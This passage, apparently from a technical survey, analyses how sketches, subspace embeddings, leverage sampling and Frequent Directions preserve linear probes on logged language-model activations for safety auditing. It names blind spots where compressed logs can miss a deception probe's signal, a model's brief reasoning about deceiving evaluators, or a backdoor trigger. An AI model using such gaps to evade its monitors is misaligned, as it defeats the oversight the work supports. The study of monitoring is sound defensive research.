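These sketches are smaller than any in the cost table, including those for a single readout on a single activation. This is consistent with the bound because classification accuracy is a much weaker requirement. A classifier is right whenever the correct class has the highest score, so errors smaller than the gap between scores don't change the answer. Networks fine-tuned for classification tend to cluster the activations of each class around a common centre, which leaves wide gaps. The new classifier was also refitted, so it could compensate for the distortions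 of its particular matrix. The bound covers frozen readouts, including those whose values are small.

Accuracy is also an average over test inputs, so a net loss of 0.1 percentage points doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Newly correct answers may have offset newly wrong ones. The experiment used one random seed and only the final layer, where earlier research had found that activations occupy fewer dimensions than in the middle of the network. Monitors may need the middle layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple true and false statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards. They classified these statements correctly only from the middle layers onwards.

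Compression reduces performance more on tasks that need finer distinctions. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) shortened the vectors that embedding models assign to texts. Two of the models classified texts almost as well with only 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the original number. Across the models, removing dimensions hurt document search and sentence similarity ratings more than classification.

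A random projection can preserve readouts without explaining anything about the network. Each coordinate of Πx mixes all the coordinates of x with random weights, so it has no meaning of its own, unlike the entries of a good sparse code. Researchers mostly use such projections to save memory and computation. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) compresses gradients, the vectors that indicate how to adjust a model's weights during training. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) projects activations to 64 dimensions to speed up computation, and explicitly does not claim that the activations are really 64-dimensional. An auditor can use Πx to evaluate a deception probe, but has to get the probe's weights from another source.

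## Guarantees for every readout in a subspace

Suppose an auditor has ten probes and may later want any weighted combination of them. There are infinitely many combinations, but they all lie in a subspace of at most ten dimensions. A single random matrix can preserve every vector in such a subspace, and the number of rows it needs depends on the dimension of the subspace, not on the number of readouts.

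### Subspace embeddings

Let W be a d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of activations. A matrix Π is a subspace embedding for W if

(1 − ε)‖v‖ ≤ ‖Πv‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖v‖ for every v in W.

An oblivious subspace embedding is a random matrix that meets this condition with probability at least 1 − δ for any W that does not depend on the draw. Drawing the matrix requires knowing d, but not W. Sarlós introduced the idea in 2006 to speed up least-squares regression.

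Here ε limits the error in lengths, whereas for finite lists it limited the error in squared lengths. If every length in W is right to within 10%, every squared length is right to within 21%. The polarisation identity then gives, for any w and x in W,

|Πw·Πx − w·x| ≤ (2ε + ε²)‖w‖‖x‖.

This bound requires both the activation and the readout to lie in W, but most activations have some component outside it. One remedy is to add the activation to the subspace, which raises its dimension to d + 1, and to require an embedding of all T subspaces that result from T activations. The union bound then replaces δ with δ/T, which adds few rows because the number of rows depends on δ only through its logarithm.

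### From a net of points to every vector

The union bound can't handle infinitely many vectors directly, so the usual approach is to prove the result for a finite net of points and then extend it to the vectors in between. *Sketching in Regression* (Das, Das Gupta and Goswami, 2026) works through the argument with explicit constants.

1. Since Π is linear, it is enough to consider vectors of length 1 in W.
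2. Pick unit vectors in W one at a time, each more than a distance η from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every unit vector in W is now within η of a chosen point. Balls of radius η/2 around the points don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + η/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2/η)^d points.
3. Apply the finite-list result to these points. It requires m to grow with the logarithm of their number, which is proportional to d.
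4. Take any unit vector v in W. Its nearest net point p₀ misses it by at most η. Rescaled to length 1, the remainder is itself within η of a net point, and so on. This gives v = p₀ + c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …, where the size of each cⱼ is at most η^j.

If Π preserves the length of every net point to within a factor of 1 ± η, the length of Πv is at most (1 + η)(1 + η + η² + …), which equals (1 + η)/(1 − η). A similar calculation shows that it is at least (1 − 3η)/(1 − η). Setting η = ε/3 puts both bounds between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

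With Das and colleagues' constants, the argument requires

m ≥ (25.92/ε²)(d ln(7/ε) + ln(2/δ)).

For the auditor's ten probes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 124,000 rows, 30 times the width of a 4,096-dimensional model. Much of that number comes from loose bounds in the proof. A coarser net with η = 1/4 has at most 9^d points, and the error in squared length anywhere on the unit sphere of W is at most twice the largest error on that net. With this net, the proof requires only about 13,000 rows.

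### The singular-value form

Considering the whole subspace at once gives a sharper bound. Let U be an n × d matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning W. Every v in W equals Uz for some vector z with d entries, and v and z have the same Euclidean length. Π is therefore a subspace embedding for W exactly when the m × d matrix ΠU multiplies the length of every z by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The largest and smallest of these factors are the largest and smallest singular values of ΠU, so anyone who knows W can compute them and find the smallest ε that holds for a particular draw of Π.

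In a Gaussian sketch, the kind used above for finite lists, the entries of ΠU have the same distribution as those of Π, whatever W is, so the width n has no effect. When m and d are large, the extreme singular values are close to 1 ± √(d/m), which means that

ε ≈ √(d/m), or m ≈ d/ε².

A theorem of Davidson and Szarek shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ε is at most (√d + √(2 ln(2/δ)))/√m, where the second term in the numerator allows for unlucky draws. For ten dimensions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this requires about 4,120 rows, a thirtieth of the number from Das and colleagues' net. Das and colleagues themselves note that bounding the singular values directly works better for Gaussian sketches. Using the remedy above to cover a million activations outside W as well raises the number to about 9,020.

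A crude approximation needs far fewer rows. An embedding must have at least d rows, since otherwise Π would send some non-zero vector in W to zero. Chenakkod, Dereziński and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimal Embedding Dimension for Sparse Subspace Embeddings* that a Gaussian sketch with slightly more than d rows, such as 1.1d, has an error that stays bounded as d grows. With 2d rows, it multiplies lengths by factors between about 0.29 and 1.71.

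### The Nelson–Nguyễn lower bound

No other random matrix can work with far fewer rows than a Gaussian one. Nelson and Nguyễn prove that any oblivious subspace embedding with ε and δ below 1/3 needs at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² rows, or a constant times n if that is smaller. The lower bound cannot exceed n because the identity matrix has n rows and preserves every vector exactly.

The proof uses Yao's minimax principle. If a random matrix works for each subspace with probability 1 − δ, then some fixed matrix must work for a randomly chosen subspace with at least the same probability. It is therefore enough to show that any fixed matrix with too few rows fails on a typical random subspace.

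If a matrix keeps only m of the n coordinates of d random perpendicular vectors, with m much smaller than n, the shortened vectors are not quite perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between the last vector and the span of the others is typically about √(d/m). Some combinations of the vectors therefore come out longer than others, by a ratio of about 1 + √(d/m). To keep this ratio within 1 + ε, m has to be of order d/ε².

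A matrix could also stretch the coordinates it keeps by different amounts. This might cancel the imbalance, but at least half the time the ratio stays the same or grows. The subspace is random, so a long direction and a short one are equally likely to have swapped positions.

The theorem establishes how the required number of rows grows, but not how many rows are needed in practice. Das and colleagues derived explicit constants for the part of the bound that grows with ln(d/δ). For d = 41, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that part requires only about 8 rows, fewer than the 41 that any embedding needs. The Gaussian formula gives a better estimate of the number needed in practice.

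### Sketching coordinates

Subspace embeddings apply to activations in two ways. The first is to shorten each activation from n numbers to m, as with finite lists. Based on the typical error, m is about 100d at ε = 0.1, so for a model of width 4,096 a Gaussian sketch saves nothing unless d is below about 41. If the failure probability has to be at most 1%, the Davidson–Szarek bound guarantees a saving only up to d = 9.

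The table compares the size of the sketch with the space needed to store an activation's component in W exactly. The sketch sizes allow a 1% chance of failure.

| Dimension d | Numbers for exact storage, if W is known | Sketch with ε = 0.3 | Sketch with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 460 | 4,120 |
| 41 | 41 | 1,040 | 9,330 |
| 128 | 128 | 2,360 | 21,200 |
| 400 | 400 | 6,010 | 54,100 |

Matrices with perpendicular rows of equal length give somewhat smaller errors when m is a large fraction of n. Their typical error is about √(d/m − d/n), which falls to zero at m = n because Π is then a rotation. At d = 41 and ε = 0.1, using these matrices halves the sketch to about 2,050 numbers. At d = 400, the sketch saves only 9% of the original storage.

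As with finite lists, the guarantee is weak for small readouts. With ε = 0.1, the error can reach 0.21‖w‖‖x‖, nearly five times the value of the earlier readout with a cosine of 0.045.

A guarantee for a subspace can also require a longer sketch than one for a finite list. Ten thousand probes pointing in all directions span the full 4,096 dimensions, so d = n and a subspace embedding can't be shorter than the activation itself. The finite-list guarantee covered the same number of probes on a million activations with 1,840 rows, at an allowed error of 0.3. Subspace embeddings are useful when there are infinitely many possible readouts but they all lie in a subspace with few dimensions.

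### Sketching tokens

The second use reduces the number of activations and leaves their width alone. Stack T activations as the rows of a T × n matrix X. For a readout w, the vector Xw lists its values on all T tokens, and ‖Xw‖/√T is their root-mean-square. As w varies, Xw moves within a subspace of at most n dimensions, however many tokens there are. If Π has T columns and embeds this subspace, then

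(1 − ε)‖Xw‖ ≤ ‖ΠXw‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖Xw‖ for every readout w.

*Optimal Oblivious Subspace Embeddings with Near-Optimal Sparsity* (Chenakkod, Dereziński and Dong, 2024) describes this way of shrinking any tall matrix. Each row of ΠX is a random weighted sum of activations, so it still has n coordinates but no longer corresponds to a single token.

The subspace to preserve now has dimension n. For a width of 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the sketch needs about 410,000 combined rows, or 452,000 for a 1% chance of failure, whether there are a billion tokens or a trillion. With that many rows, the root-mean-square value of every possible readout is accurate to within about 10%.

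This error is relative, so the guarantee covers weak readouts as well as strong ones. The sketch also preserves, to within 10%, the root-mean-square value of the direction with 0.2% of the variance, which an approximation could erase while still explaining 99% of the total. This is consistent with the earlier result that an approximation confined to fewer than n dimensions must lose some readout completely, because a token sketch keeps all n dimensions and discards the identity of the tokens instead.

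The guarantee holds for every readout in the subspace, but it covers only an average over inputs. Suppose one readout equals 1 on each of a million tokens, while another equals 1,000 on a single token and 0 on the rest. Both have a root-mean-square value of 1. If the second readout is a deception probe, the one token where it fired may be the only one that matters, but an auditor with only the sketch could not count or find the tokens above an alarm threshold.

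### When exact storage is cheaper

In both cases, an exact alternative may make the sketch unnecessary. If the developer knows W, it can store the d numbers in Uᵀx. Any readout in W can be written as w = Uz for some z, so w·x = z·(Uᵀx) exactly. For a 41-dimensional subspace, this takes 41 numbers per activation, while the Gaussian sketch takes 4,100 for a typical length error of 10%.

Some useful subspaces are known in advance. Attention heads, for example, move information between tokens, and each head in Llama 2 7B computes what it passes on from 128 weighted sums of the activation, apart from a rescaling. The weights are part of the model, so anyone who has it can compute and store those 128 sums. A sketch covering the same subspace at ε = 0.1 would be several times longer than the original activation.

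The factor of 1/ε² arises because the readouts aren't known in advance. It may be worth accepting if an auditor wants to keep its probes secret until the developer has committed to a log. The developer could then store Πx without learning which subspace the auditor cares about, as long as the auditor chose its probes independently of Π. This still saves storage only when the subspace has few dimensions.

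The exact alternative to a token sketch is the Gram matrix G = XᵀX, an n × n table built by adding up xxᵀ over the tokens. The mean square of any readout w is wᵀGw/T, exact apart from rounding. G is symmetric, so at a width of 4,096 it has 8.4 million distinct entries. The token sketch has 410,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 1.7 billion, so it takes 200 times as much space and is less accurate. G can also be computed without knowing the readouts, so keeping them secret is no reason to prefer the sketch.

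Even if we lower the accuracy by using only 2n rows, where lengths can be wrong by 71%, the sketch still has four times as many entries as G. The error matrix M defined earlier is the Gram matrix of the errors x − x̂, divided by T.

It would be hard to improve much on the Gram matrix's size. Chenakkod, Dereziński and colleagues cite a lower bound by Clarkson and Woodruff, under which any method that reads a dataset once and solves least-squares problems to within a constant factor needs on the order of n² ln(nT) bits for n unknowns and T data points. The Gram matrix takes up about that much space at ordinary precision. An embedding of X together with the target values is enough to solve such a problem, so it can't be much smaller.

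### Sparse embeddings

A token sketch can be faster to update than the Gram matrix if Π is mostly zeros. With a dense Π of 410,000 rows, adding one activation to the sketch takes about 1.7 billion multiplications, roughly a quarter of what a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process the token. Updating the Gram matrix takes about 8.4 million. If each column of Π has only s non-zero entries, adding an activation to the sketch takes s × 4,096 multiplications.

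The simplest sparse sketch, CountSketch, has s = 1. It adds each activation to one randomly chosen row, with a random sign. Its weakness is collisions. If two important tokens land in the same row with opposite signs, a readout with equal values on both tokens and zero elsewhere disappears from the sketch. As in the birthday paradox, avoiding all collisions among d items takes on the order of d² rows. Das and colleagues prove an explicit version of this limit. For d = 4,096, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, any sketch with one non-zero entry per column needs at least 23 million rows to work for every subspace of a sufficiently large dataset.

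Nelson and Nguyễn conjectured in 2013 that about ln(d/δ)/ε non-zero entries per column would be enough to reduce the number of rows to the optimal order, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Beretta, Bombari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Injectivity of the SparseStack* that the net argument does not help here, because the matrix is far too likely to map a vector with only two non-zero coordinates to zero for a union bound over the exponentially many points of a net.

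Chenakkod, Dereziński and colleagues were the first to reach the optimal number of rows with a sparse matrix, using about ln⁴(d/δ)/ε⁶ non-zero entries per column. Chenakkod and colleagues (2024) reduced the dependence on accuracy to about 1/ε, but extra powers of the logarithm remained. In *Optimal Subspace Embeddings*, Chenakkod, Dereziński and Dong (2025) then proved the conjecture except for factors smaller than any power of ln d. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), from a workshop at the Simons Institute, still lists the conjecture as an open problem.

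*SparseStack Is an Optimal Oblivious Subspace Embedding* (Heidary, 2026) settled it with a proof that language models derived under Heidary's direction and the proof checker Lean verified. A SparseStack is s independent CountSketches, stacked and rescaled, so two tokens that collide in one block will probably not collide in the others.

If the constant in this theorem were 1, about 83 non-zero entries per column would be enough at d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1. Adding a token would then take about 340,000 multiplications, a twenty-fifth of the number needed to update the Gram matrix. The actual constant is probably larger. Das and colleagues examined this gap for regression problems and concluded that existing theorems guarantee a useful speed-up only for datasets larger than most people have.

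Activation logs can be that large. With a billion tokens, even the 45 million combined rows that Das and colleagues' general bound requires at this width would be a large reduction. But updating the Gram matrix for one layer takes only about 0.1% of the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter model, so a developer has little reason to accept an approximate answer and a file much larger than the Gram matrix to save part of that compute.

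### Subspace injection

An embedding limits errors in both directions, but an auditor who finds nothing mainly worries about signals that the sketch has shrunk. Camaño, Epperly and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Linear Algebra Algorithms with Structured Random Matrices*, study a weaker condition that covers only this side. A random matrix is an oblivious subspace injection if it preserves squared lengths on average and if, for any fixed W, with probability at least 95%,

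‖Πv‖² ≥ α‖v‖² for every v in W,

where α is a positive constant. There is no uniform upper limit on how much Π may stretch a vector.

The lower limit is easier to satisfy. The squared length of Πv is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each row, so a single large term can make it much too big, but it can be close to zero only if every term is small. Camaño and colleagues tested SparseStacks with four non-zero entries per column and m = 2d, on coordinate subspaces with between 100 and 10 million dimensions. The smallest stretch stayed roughly constant, while the largest grew with d. They conjectured that a constant number of non-zero entries per column would always be enough for injection.

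Huang, Rudelson and Tikhomirov disproved this in *Well-invertible column subsets of sparse matrices are rare* (2026). Their counterexample starts from one coordinate, which affects only s rows of the sketch. For each of those rows, they find many other coordinates that also affect it but otherwise have no rows in common. Giving each of these coordinates a small weight cancels the first coordinate's contribution and leaves only small entries spread over many other rows. The more of these coordinates there are, the closer the sketched vector gets to zero, and a large enough subspace nearly always has enough of them.

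Beretta and colleagues then proved that the right number is about √(ln d), apart from a much smaller factor. They used Gemini 4 for most of the proof and checked it in Lean. An embedding with a comparable number of rows needs about ln d. Camaño and colleagues could hardly have seen such slow growth in their experiments, since √(ln d) is still only about 4 at d = 10 million.

Injection is enough to guarantee that a token sketch doesn't lose a signal. If a readout's root-mean-square value in the sketch is r, its true value is at most r/√α, and this holds for all readouts at once. A Gaussian sketch with 2n rows has α of about 0.086, so the true value is at most 3.4 times the sketched one. At a width of 4,096, this takes about 8,200 combined rows instead of 410,000. However, some readouts may look much stronger than they are, which leads to false alarms. *Comparison theorems for the extreme eigenvalues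 of a random symmetric matrix* (Tropp, 2026) proves a stricter version for SparseStacks, with α = 1/2 at 64 rows per dimension and a number of non-zero entries that grows with ln d.

Injection is not enough for accurate measurement. Camaño and colleagues show that it guarantees an error within a constant factor of the best possible in regression and low-rank approximation, but say that their methods can't bring that factor close to 1. Huang and colleagues cite Townsend and Wang's *Oblivious subspace injection is not enough for relative error* (2026) on these limitations.

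Injection does not prevent a frozen readout on sketched coordinates from losing the entire signal. Take a plane in which Π multiplies squared lengths by 2.91 along one axis and by 0.086 along the other, the two extremes for a Gaussian sketch with 2d rows. Let w and x be the unit vectors (0.169, 0.986) and (0.169, −0.986). The true readout is w·x = −0.94, almost the largest magnitude possible. In the sketch, the two terms of this dot product become 2.91 × 0.029 and −0.086 × 0.971, which cancel, so the auditor reads zero. Both sketched vectors are still nonzero, and someone who knew the plane could undo the stretching and recover x exactly. The frozen readout fails because it depends on the angle between w and x, which injection's lower limit on lengths does not preserve.

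## Guarantees fitted to the data

A random sketch has to work for whichever subspace it is given, so its length grows with 1/ε². An approximation fitted to the activations can instead keep the directions in which they vary most. Its guarantee covers every readout whose variance is well above some level λ, but the approximation can lose readouts with less variance.

### Keeping the largest directions

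Let X again be the T × n matrix of activations, after subtracting their mean. The covariance matrix XᵀX/T has n perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ, known as the principal directions. The variances along them are σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … ≥ σₙ², where each σᵢ is a singular value of X divided by √T. The truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps the first r directions,

x̂ = (u₁·x)u₁ + … + (uᵣ·x)uᵣ,

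and so stores r numbers per activation. For a unit readout w, the mean squared error is

(w·uᵣ₊₁)²σᵣ₊₁² + … + (w·uₙ)²σₙ².

The squared components of w add up to 1, so this error is at most σᵣ₊₁², and the readout along uᵣ₊₁ reaches that limit. The largest root-mean-square error for any unit readout is therefore exactly σᵣ₊₁.

By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no approximation confined to r dimensions has a smaller worst-case error than the truncated SVD. The first r + 1 principal directions span one more dimension than the approximation has, so some unit readout in their span is perpendicular to the approximation and returns zero on it. The approximation loses all of that readout's variance, which is a weighted average of the first r + 1 variances and so at least σᵣ₊₁². The truncated SVD also has the smallest total error, as Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues (2015) note in *Frequent Directions*.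 The theorem doesn't apply to sparse codes, which can use different directions for different activations.

Consider a made-up spectrum in which the i-th variance is 1/i and the width is 4,096. The variances add up to about 8.9.

| Directions kept, r | Share of total variance lost | Largest share of total variance that a unit readout can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 41.8% | 0.112% |
| 256 | 31.1% | 0.044% |
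| 1,024 | 15.6% | 0.011% |
| 2,048 | 7.8% | 0.005% |

With 1,024 directions, the approximation loses 15.6% of the variance, spread over 3,072 directions, none of which holds more than 0.011% of the total. A readout that carries 0.2% of the variance can therefore lose at most about 5.5% of its own signal. The approximation in the earlier example completely erased a readout of that size, even though it did better by the usual measure, explaining 99% of the variance.

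The worst readout's error is only 2.9 times that of a random readout. An oblivious sketch of the same length has a typical squared error on any readout of about 0.1% of the activation's squared length, which is nine times the worst case here.

However, the approximation drops all 3,072 directions after the first 1,024. The bound is also an average over the activations used for the fit, so it can hold even when an activation that points mostly along a dropped direction loses most of its length.

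### Effective dimension

In the truncated SVD, the 1,024th direction survives intact and the 1,025th vanishes, although their variances are nearly equal. Effective dimension replaces this cut-off with a gradual one. For a floor λ, it is

d_eff(λ) = σ₁²/(σ₁² + λ) + … + σₙ²/(σₙ² + λ).

A direction with variance 100λ counts as 0.99, one with variance λ as 0.5, and one with variance λ/100 as about 0.01. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a thesis on randomised matrix algorithms, describes the sum of these values over all directions as a continuous stand-in for the rank of a matrix. The sum equals the rank at λ = 0 and falls towards zero as λ grows.

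For the spectrum above, each term is 1/(1 + λi). At λ = 0.01 the sum is about 373, although only 100 directions have a variance of 0.01 or more. Those 100 contribute 69. The other 3,996 each contribute little, but together they add 304.

| Floor λ | As a share of total variance | Directions at or above the floor | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 100 | 373 |
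| 0.001 | 0.011% | 1,000 | 1,628 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0011% | 4,096 | 3,433 |

A floor can also be chosen to give the effective dimension a known upper limit. *Input Sparsity Time Low-Rank Approximation via Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (Cohen, Musco and Musco, 2015) sets λ to the variance outside the first r directions, divided by r. The first r terms of the sum are then at most 1 each. The remaining terms are at most σᵢ²/λ each, and these bounds add up to r. The effective dimension is therefore at most 2r for any spectrum.

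### Sampling tokens by leverage

Effective dimension determines how many tokens an auditor has to keep to estimate the variance of every readout above the floor. A uniform random sample can miss the few tokens that some readout depends on, but leverage scores identify those tokens.

The leverage score of token i is

τᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ,

with a pseudo-inverse if XᵀX has no inverse. It equals the largest share that token i takes of any readout's total squared value. A score of 1 means that some readout is non-zero on that token alone. The scores add up to the rank of X, which is at most n. Chenakkod and colleagues note that for a d-dimensional subspace it is enough to sample on the order of d ln d rows in proportion to their scores, if a constant-factor error is acceptable.

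Ordinary leverage treats a readout with almost no variance as seriously as one with a lot. The ridge leverage score adds the floor:

τᵢ(λ) = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + TλI)⁻¹xᵢ.

*Ridge Leverage Score Sampling for ℓₚ Subspace Approximation* (2024) gives an equivalent form of the ridge score as a token's largest share of any unit readout w. The share is now (w·xᵢ)² divided by the sum of the readout's total squared value and Tλ. Adding Tλ has the same effect as adding imaginary tokens that give every readout a small baseline, so no real token can dominate a readout whose variance is far below λ. The ridge scores add up to d_eff(λ).

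Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure draws tokens with probability proportional to these scores and gives each drawn token a weight inversely proportional to its probability. Without the weights, high-leverage tokens would count too much. With high probability, the estimated variance of every unit readout w is then within

ε × (variance of w + λ)

of the true one. *Optimal Sketching Bounds for Exp-concave Stochastic Minimization* (2018) calls a sample with this kind of property a (λ, ε)-spectral approximation. At ε = 0.1, a readout with variance λ has an error of at most 20%. A readout with variance below λ/9 can vanish from the sample altogether.

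The number of draws is proportional to d_eff(λ) ln(d_eff(λ)/δ)/ε². Cohen and colleagues don't specify the constant, but one follows from the concentration inequality in their proof. The formula then gives about a million tokens for the spectrum above, with λ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. This sample is 0.1% of a billion-token log, but it takes nearly 500 times as much space as the Gram matrix, which gives the same variances exactly. Keeping tokens, however, lets an auditor look up the text behind them or run a non-linear probe on their activations.

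Leverage sampling is also much better than a token sketch at finding extreme values. The earlier readout equals 1,000 on one token in a million and 0 on the rest. At λ = 0.01, that token has a ridge leverage of 0.99, out of a total of 373. A leverage sample of 3,000 tokens would almost certainly include it, while a uniform sample of the same size would have a 0.3% chance. However, a value of 1,000 is extraordinary in this example, because a typical activation has length 3. If the readout equaled 3 on that token, it would give the token a ridge leverage of only about 0.0009, little more than twice the average.

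Simpler sampling schemes may do almost as well. A token's ridge leverage is never more than its activation's squared length divided by Tλ, so sampling in proportion to squared length also gives the guarantee but needs more draws. Here these upper bounds add up to 890, compared with 373 for the exact scores, so the sample has to be 2.4 times as large. If all activations have similar lengths, this is close to uniform sampling. The advantage of exact scores grows as the floor λ falls, and at λ = 0.0001 sampling by squared length needs a sample 26 times as large.

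Much of the research on ridge leverage scores is about how to avoid computing them exactly. *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014), which introduced the scores, dealt with tables of similarities between every pair of data points, where computing exact scores takes as much work as solving the original problem. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) calls the method mathematically elegant but generally recommends against it for approximating such tables. Exact scores are easier to compute for activations. Once someone has inverted one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each score takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than running the model on the token.

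Computing the inverse requires a first pass over the data, but a developer can avoid that pass. Cohen and colleagues prove that adding more tokens never raises an existing token's ridge leverage. A score computed from the tokens so far is therefore an overestimate, which increases the number of samples but doesn't weaken the guarantee. *Online Row Sampling* (2016) uses this to decide whether to keep each row as it arrives, which increases the sample size by another logarithmic factor.

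### Frequent Directions

Frequent Directions, an algorithm by Ghashami and colleagues, gives a similar guarantee without randomness. It adapts a method for finding the most common items in a long stream with only a few counters. When every counter is in use, that method reduces them all by the same amount until one reaches zero, freeing it for a new item.

Frequent Directions does this with directions. It maintains a table B with ℓ rows of n numbers.

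1. Put each new activation into an empty row.
2. When the table is full, use an SVD to rotate its rows until they are perpendicular. This doesn't change ‖Bw‖ for any readout w.
3. Subtract the smallest squared row length from every squared row length, which empties at least one row.

Each subtraction of an amount a reduces ‖Bw‖² by at most a for any unit readout, but it reduces the table's total squared length by ℓa. The total removed can't exceed the total squared length of the activations, so no single readout can lose more than 1/ℓ of it. A more careful version of the argument gives, for every unit readout w and every r < ℓ,

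0 ≤ ‖Xw‖² − ‖Bw‖² ≤ ‖X − Xᵣ‖²/(ℓ − r),

where Xᵣ is the truncated SVD of X and ‖X − Xᵣ‖² is its total squared error.

Dividing by T turns these sums into variances. In the 1/i spectrum, r = 100 gives the best bound for a floor of 0.01, and the table needs 471 rows, or 1.9 million numbers. This is less than a quarter of the Gram matrix's 8.4 million. At a floor of 0.001, the table needs 2,410 rows, which take more space than the Gram matrix. Ghashami and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no method with the same guarantee can use less space on every dataset.

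The table can underestimate a readout's variance but never overestimates it. If the table gives a variance of 0.05, the true variance is between 0.05 and 0.06. If it gives zero, the true variance is at most 0.01. A developer can also build tables on separate machines and merge them, which is useful for a model that runs on many servers. But like the Gram matrix, the table doesn't record individual tokens, so a developer can't use it to find out when a readout was high.

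### Signals below the floor

Whether a signal reaches the floor depends on how often it occurs and how strong it is. If a concept appears in a fraction f of tokens and adds an amount a to its unit readout each time, its variance is f(1 − f)a². At λ = 0.01 in the example, a concept whose contribution has the same squared length as a typical activation must appear in about one token in 890 to reach the floor. If its contribution has a tenth of that squared length, it must appear in about one token in 90.

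Several signals that a safety monitor looks for could easily fall short:

- Requests for help with cyberattacks may be a tiny fraction of ordinary traffic.
- A model might reason about deceiving its evaluators for only a few tokens of a long transcript.
- A backdoor trigger, a secret phrase that switches on hidden behaviour, may never appear in the data at all. Its variance is then zero, which is below any positive floor.
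- A concept can be common but faint, if later layers amplify a small component of the activation.

The concept in the earlier example, which appears at full strength in one activation in 10,000, accounts for about 0.01% of the variance. Both the 1,024-direction SVD and the million-token sample can miss it entirely. By contrast, in a dataset where half the comments are toxic, a toxicity signal would need less than 0.5% of an activation's squared length to clear the 0.01 floor.

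This suggests an easy remedy for known risks. Raising the concept's frequency in the fitting data from one token in 10,000 to one in 100 raises its variance about a hundredfold, to almost nine times the floor. A developer who already has a probe can also store its output exactly, which adds one number per activation. Neither remedy helps with a signal nobody has thought of. The only protection then is a lower floor, which takes more storage.

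The floor also applies only to the data used for the fit. If a dropped direction has 100 times as much variance in deployment, the error along it is 100 times as large. A developer can detect such a change by computing the Gram matrix of the new activations, but only if it still has access to the full activations and not just compressed versions.

### Whether fitted features are stable

Refitting the approximation on a retrained model or from a different random seed may also give different directions. This matters for a safety argument that relies on a claim such as "the dictionary contains a feature for deception". Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, study how much such claims change, using toy models and small dictionaries whose true features are known.

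They begin with toy networks that represent 400 features in 30 dimensions. The usual measure of how much of a dimension a feature has to itself can jump from 0 to 1 when the feature's weights change from zero to almost zero. In their earlier work, a cut-off that ignored small features left the total 24.8% below its expected value in one model. Without the cut-off, the shortfall was at most 0.3% in every model.

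Ridge leverage has no such jumps. Let the columns of a matrix W be the directions along which a network writes its features, and let ℓᵢ be the ridge leverage of column i, here without the factor T. Tajfar and Tajfar prove that, for any two such matrices,

|ℓᵢ(W) − ℓᵢ(W′)| ≤ (3√3/8) × ‖W − W′‖/√λ,

where ‖W − W′‖ is the largest singular value of the difference. The constant, about 0.65, is the smallest possible. It already appears when there is one feature and one dimension. The score is then w²/(w² + λ), and its slope is steepest at w² = λ/3, where it equals 3√3/(8√λ). The theorem establishes that adding dimensions or other features never makes the score more sensitive than this.

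A lower floor therefore makes the scores less stable as well as requiring more storage, because dividing λ by 100 makes the scores up to ten times as sensitive. The theorem holds for any matrix, so it also applies to tokens. Replacing the activations in the 1/i example with their 1,024-direction SVD can change a token's ridge leverage by at most 0.20 at λ = 0.01. The extreme token with a score of 0.99 would still score at least 0.79, but the bound is useless for ordinary tokens, whose scores are far below 0.20.

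Tajfar and Tajfar also give certificates for the claim "feature i is recovered", meaning that some dictionary vector has a cosine of at least t with the true feature, ignoring sign. Suppose the best match has cosine c, and the nearest vector in a second dictionary is a distance e from that match after both are scaled to length 1. Moving a unit vector by e changes its cosine with any direction by at most e, so the second dictionary must also recover the feature if c − e ≥ t.

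The certificates worked when the second dictionary was a copy of the first with a small amount of noise added. The basic version certified 127 of 384 features, and no certificate was wrong. But when Tajfar and Tajfar trained three SAEs with 1,024 dictionary vectors from different random seeds, the certificates established nothing non-trivial about any feature. The same was true for two checkpoints from the same training run. Between checkpoints, the vectors near a typical feature moved by 21–22 degrees, while the typical feature was 3–5 degrees from the threshold.

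Cautious bounds only partly explain the failure. At a threshold of 0.927, 55% of the features were recovered from at least one seed but not from all three. The average best cosine differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds, so an average score would not have shown the changes in individual features.

These experiments did not test real language models, where the true features are unknown and nobody could compute c directly. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models drafted the proofs and the experiment code under the authors' direction, and a separate agent reviewed the proofs.

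The 55% figure also depends heavily on the strict threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, each of the three dictionaries recovered at least 97% of the features. So most features had a fairly close match in all three dictionaries, but the seed often determined whether that match met the strict threshold.

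## Guarantees for many features when few are active

A feature too rare to reach a variance floor may still be easy to recover when it occurs, if few other features are active then. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, guarantee such recovery for every feature, however rare. They assume a known dictionary, and the width they require depends heavily on whether the readout is linear.

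### Superposition

Superposition means storing N features in an activation of width n, with N larger than n. The N directions can't all be perpendicular, so features interfere with each other, but the interference may be tolerable if only k of them are active at once. Let the columns of an n × N matrix A be the feature directions v₁, …, v_N, each of length 1. Ignoring the constant b, an activation is

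x = Az,

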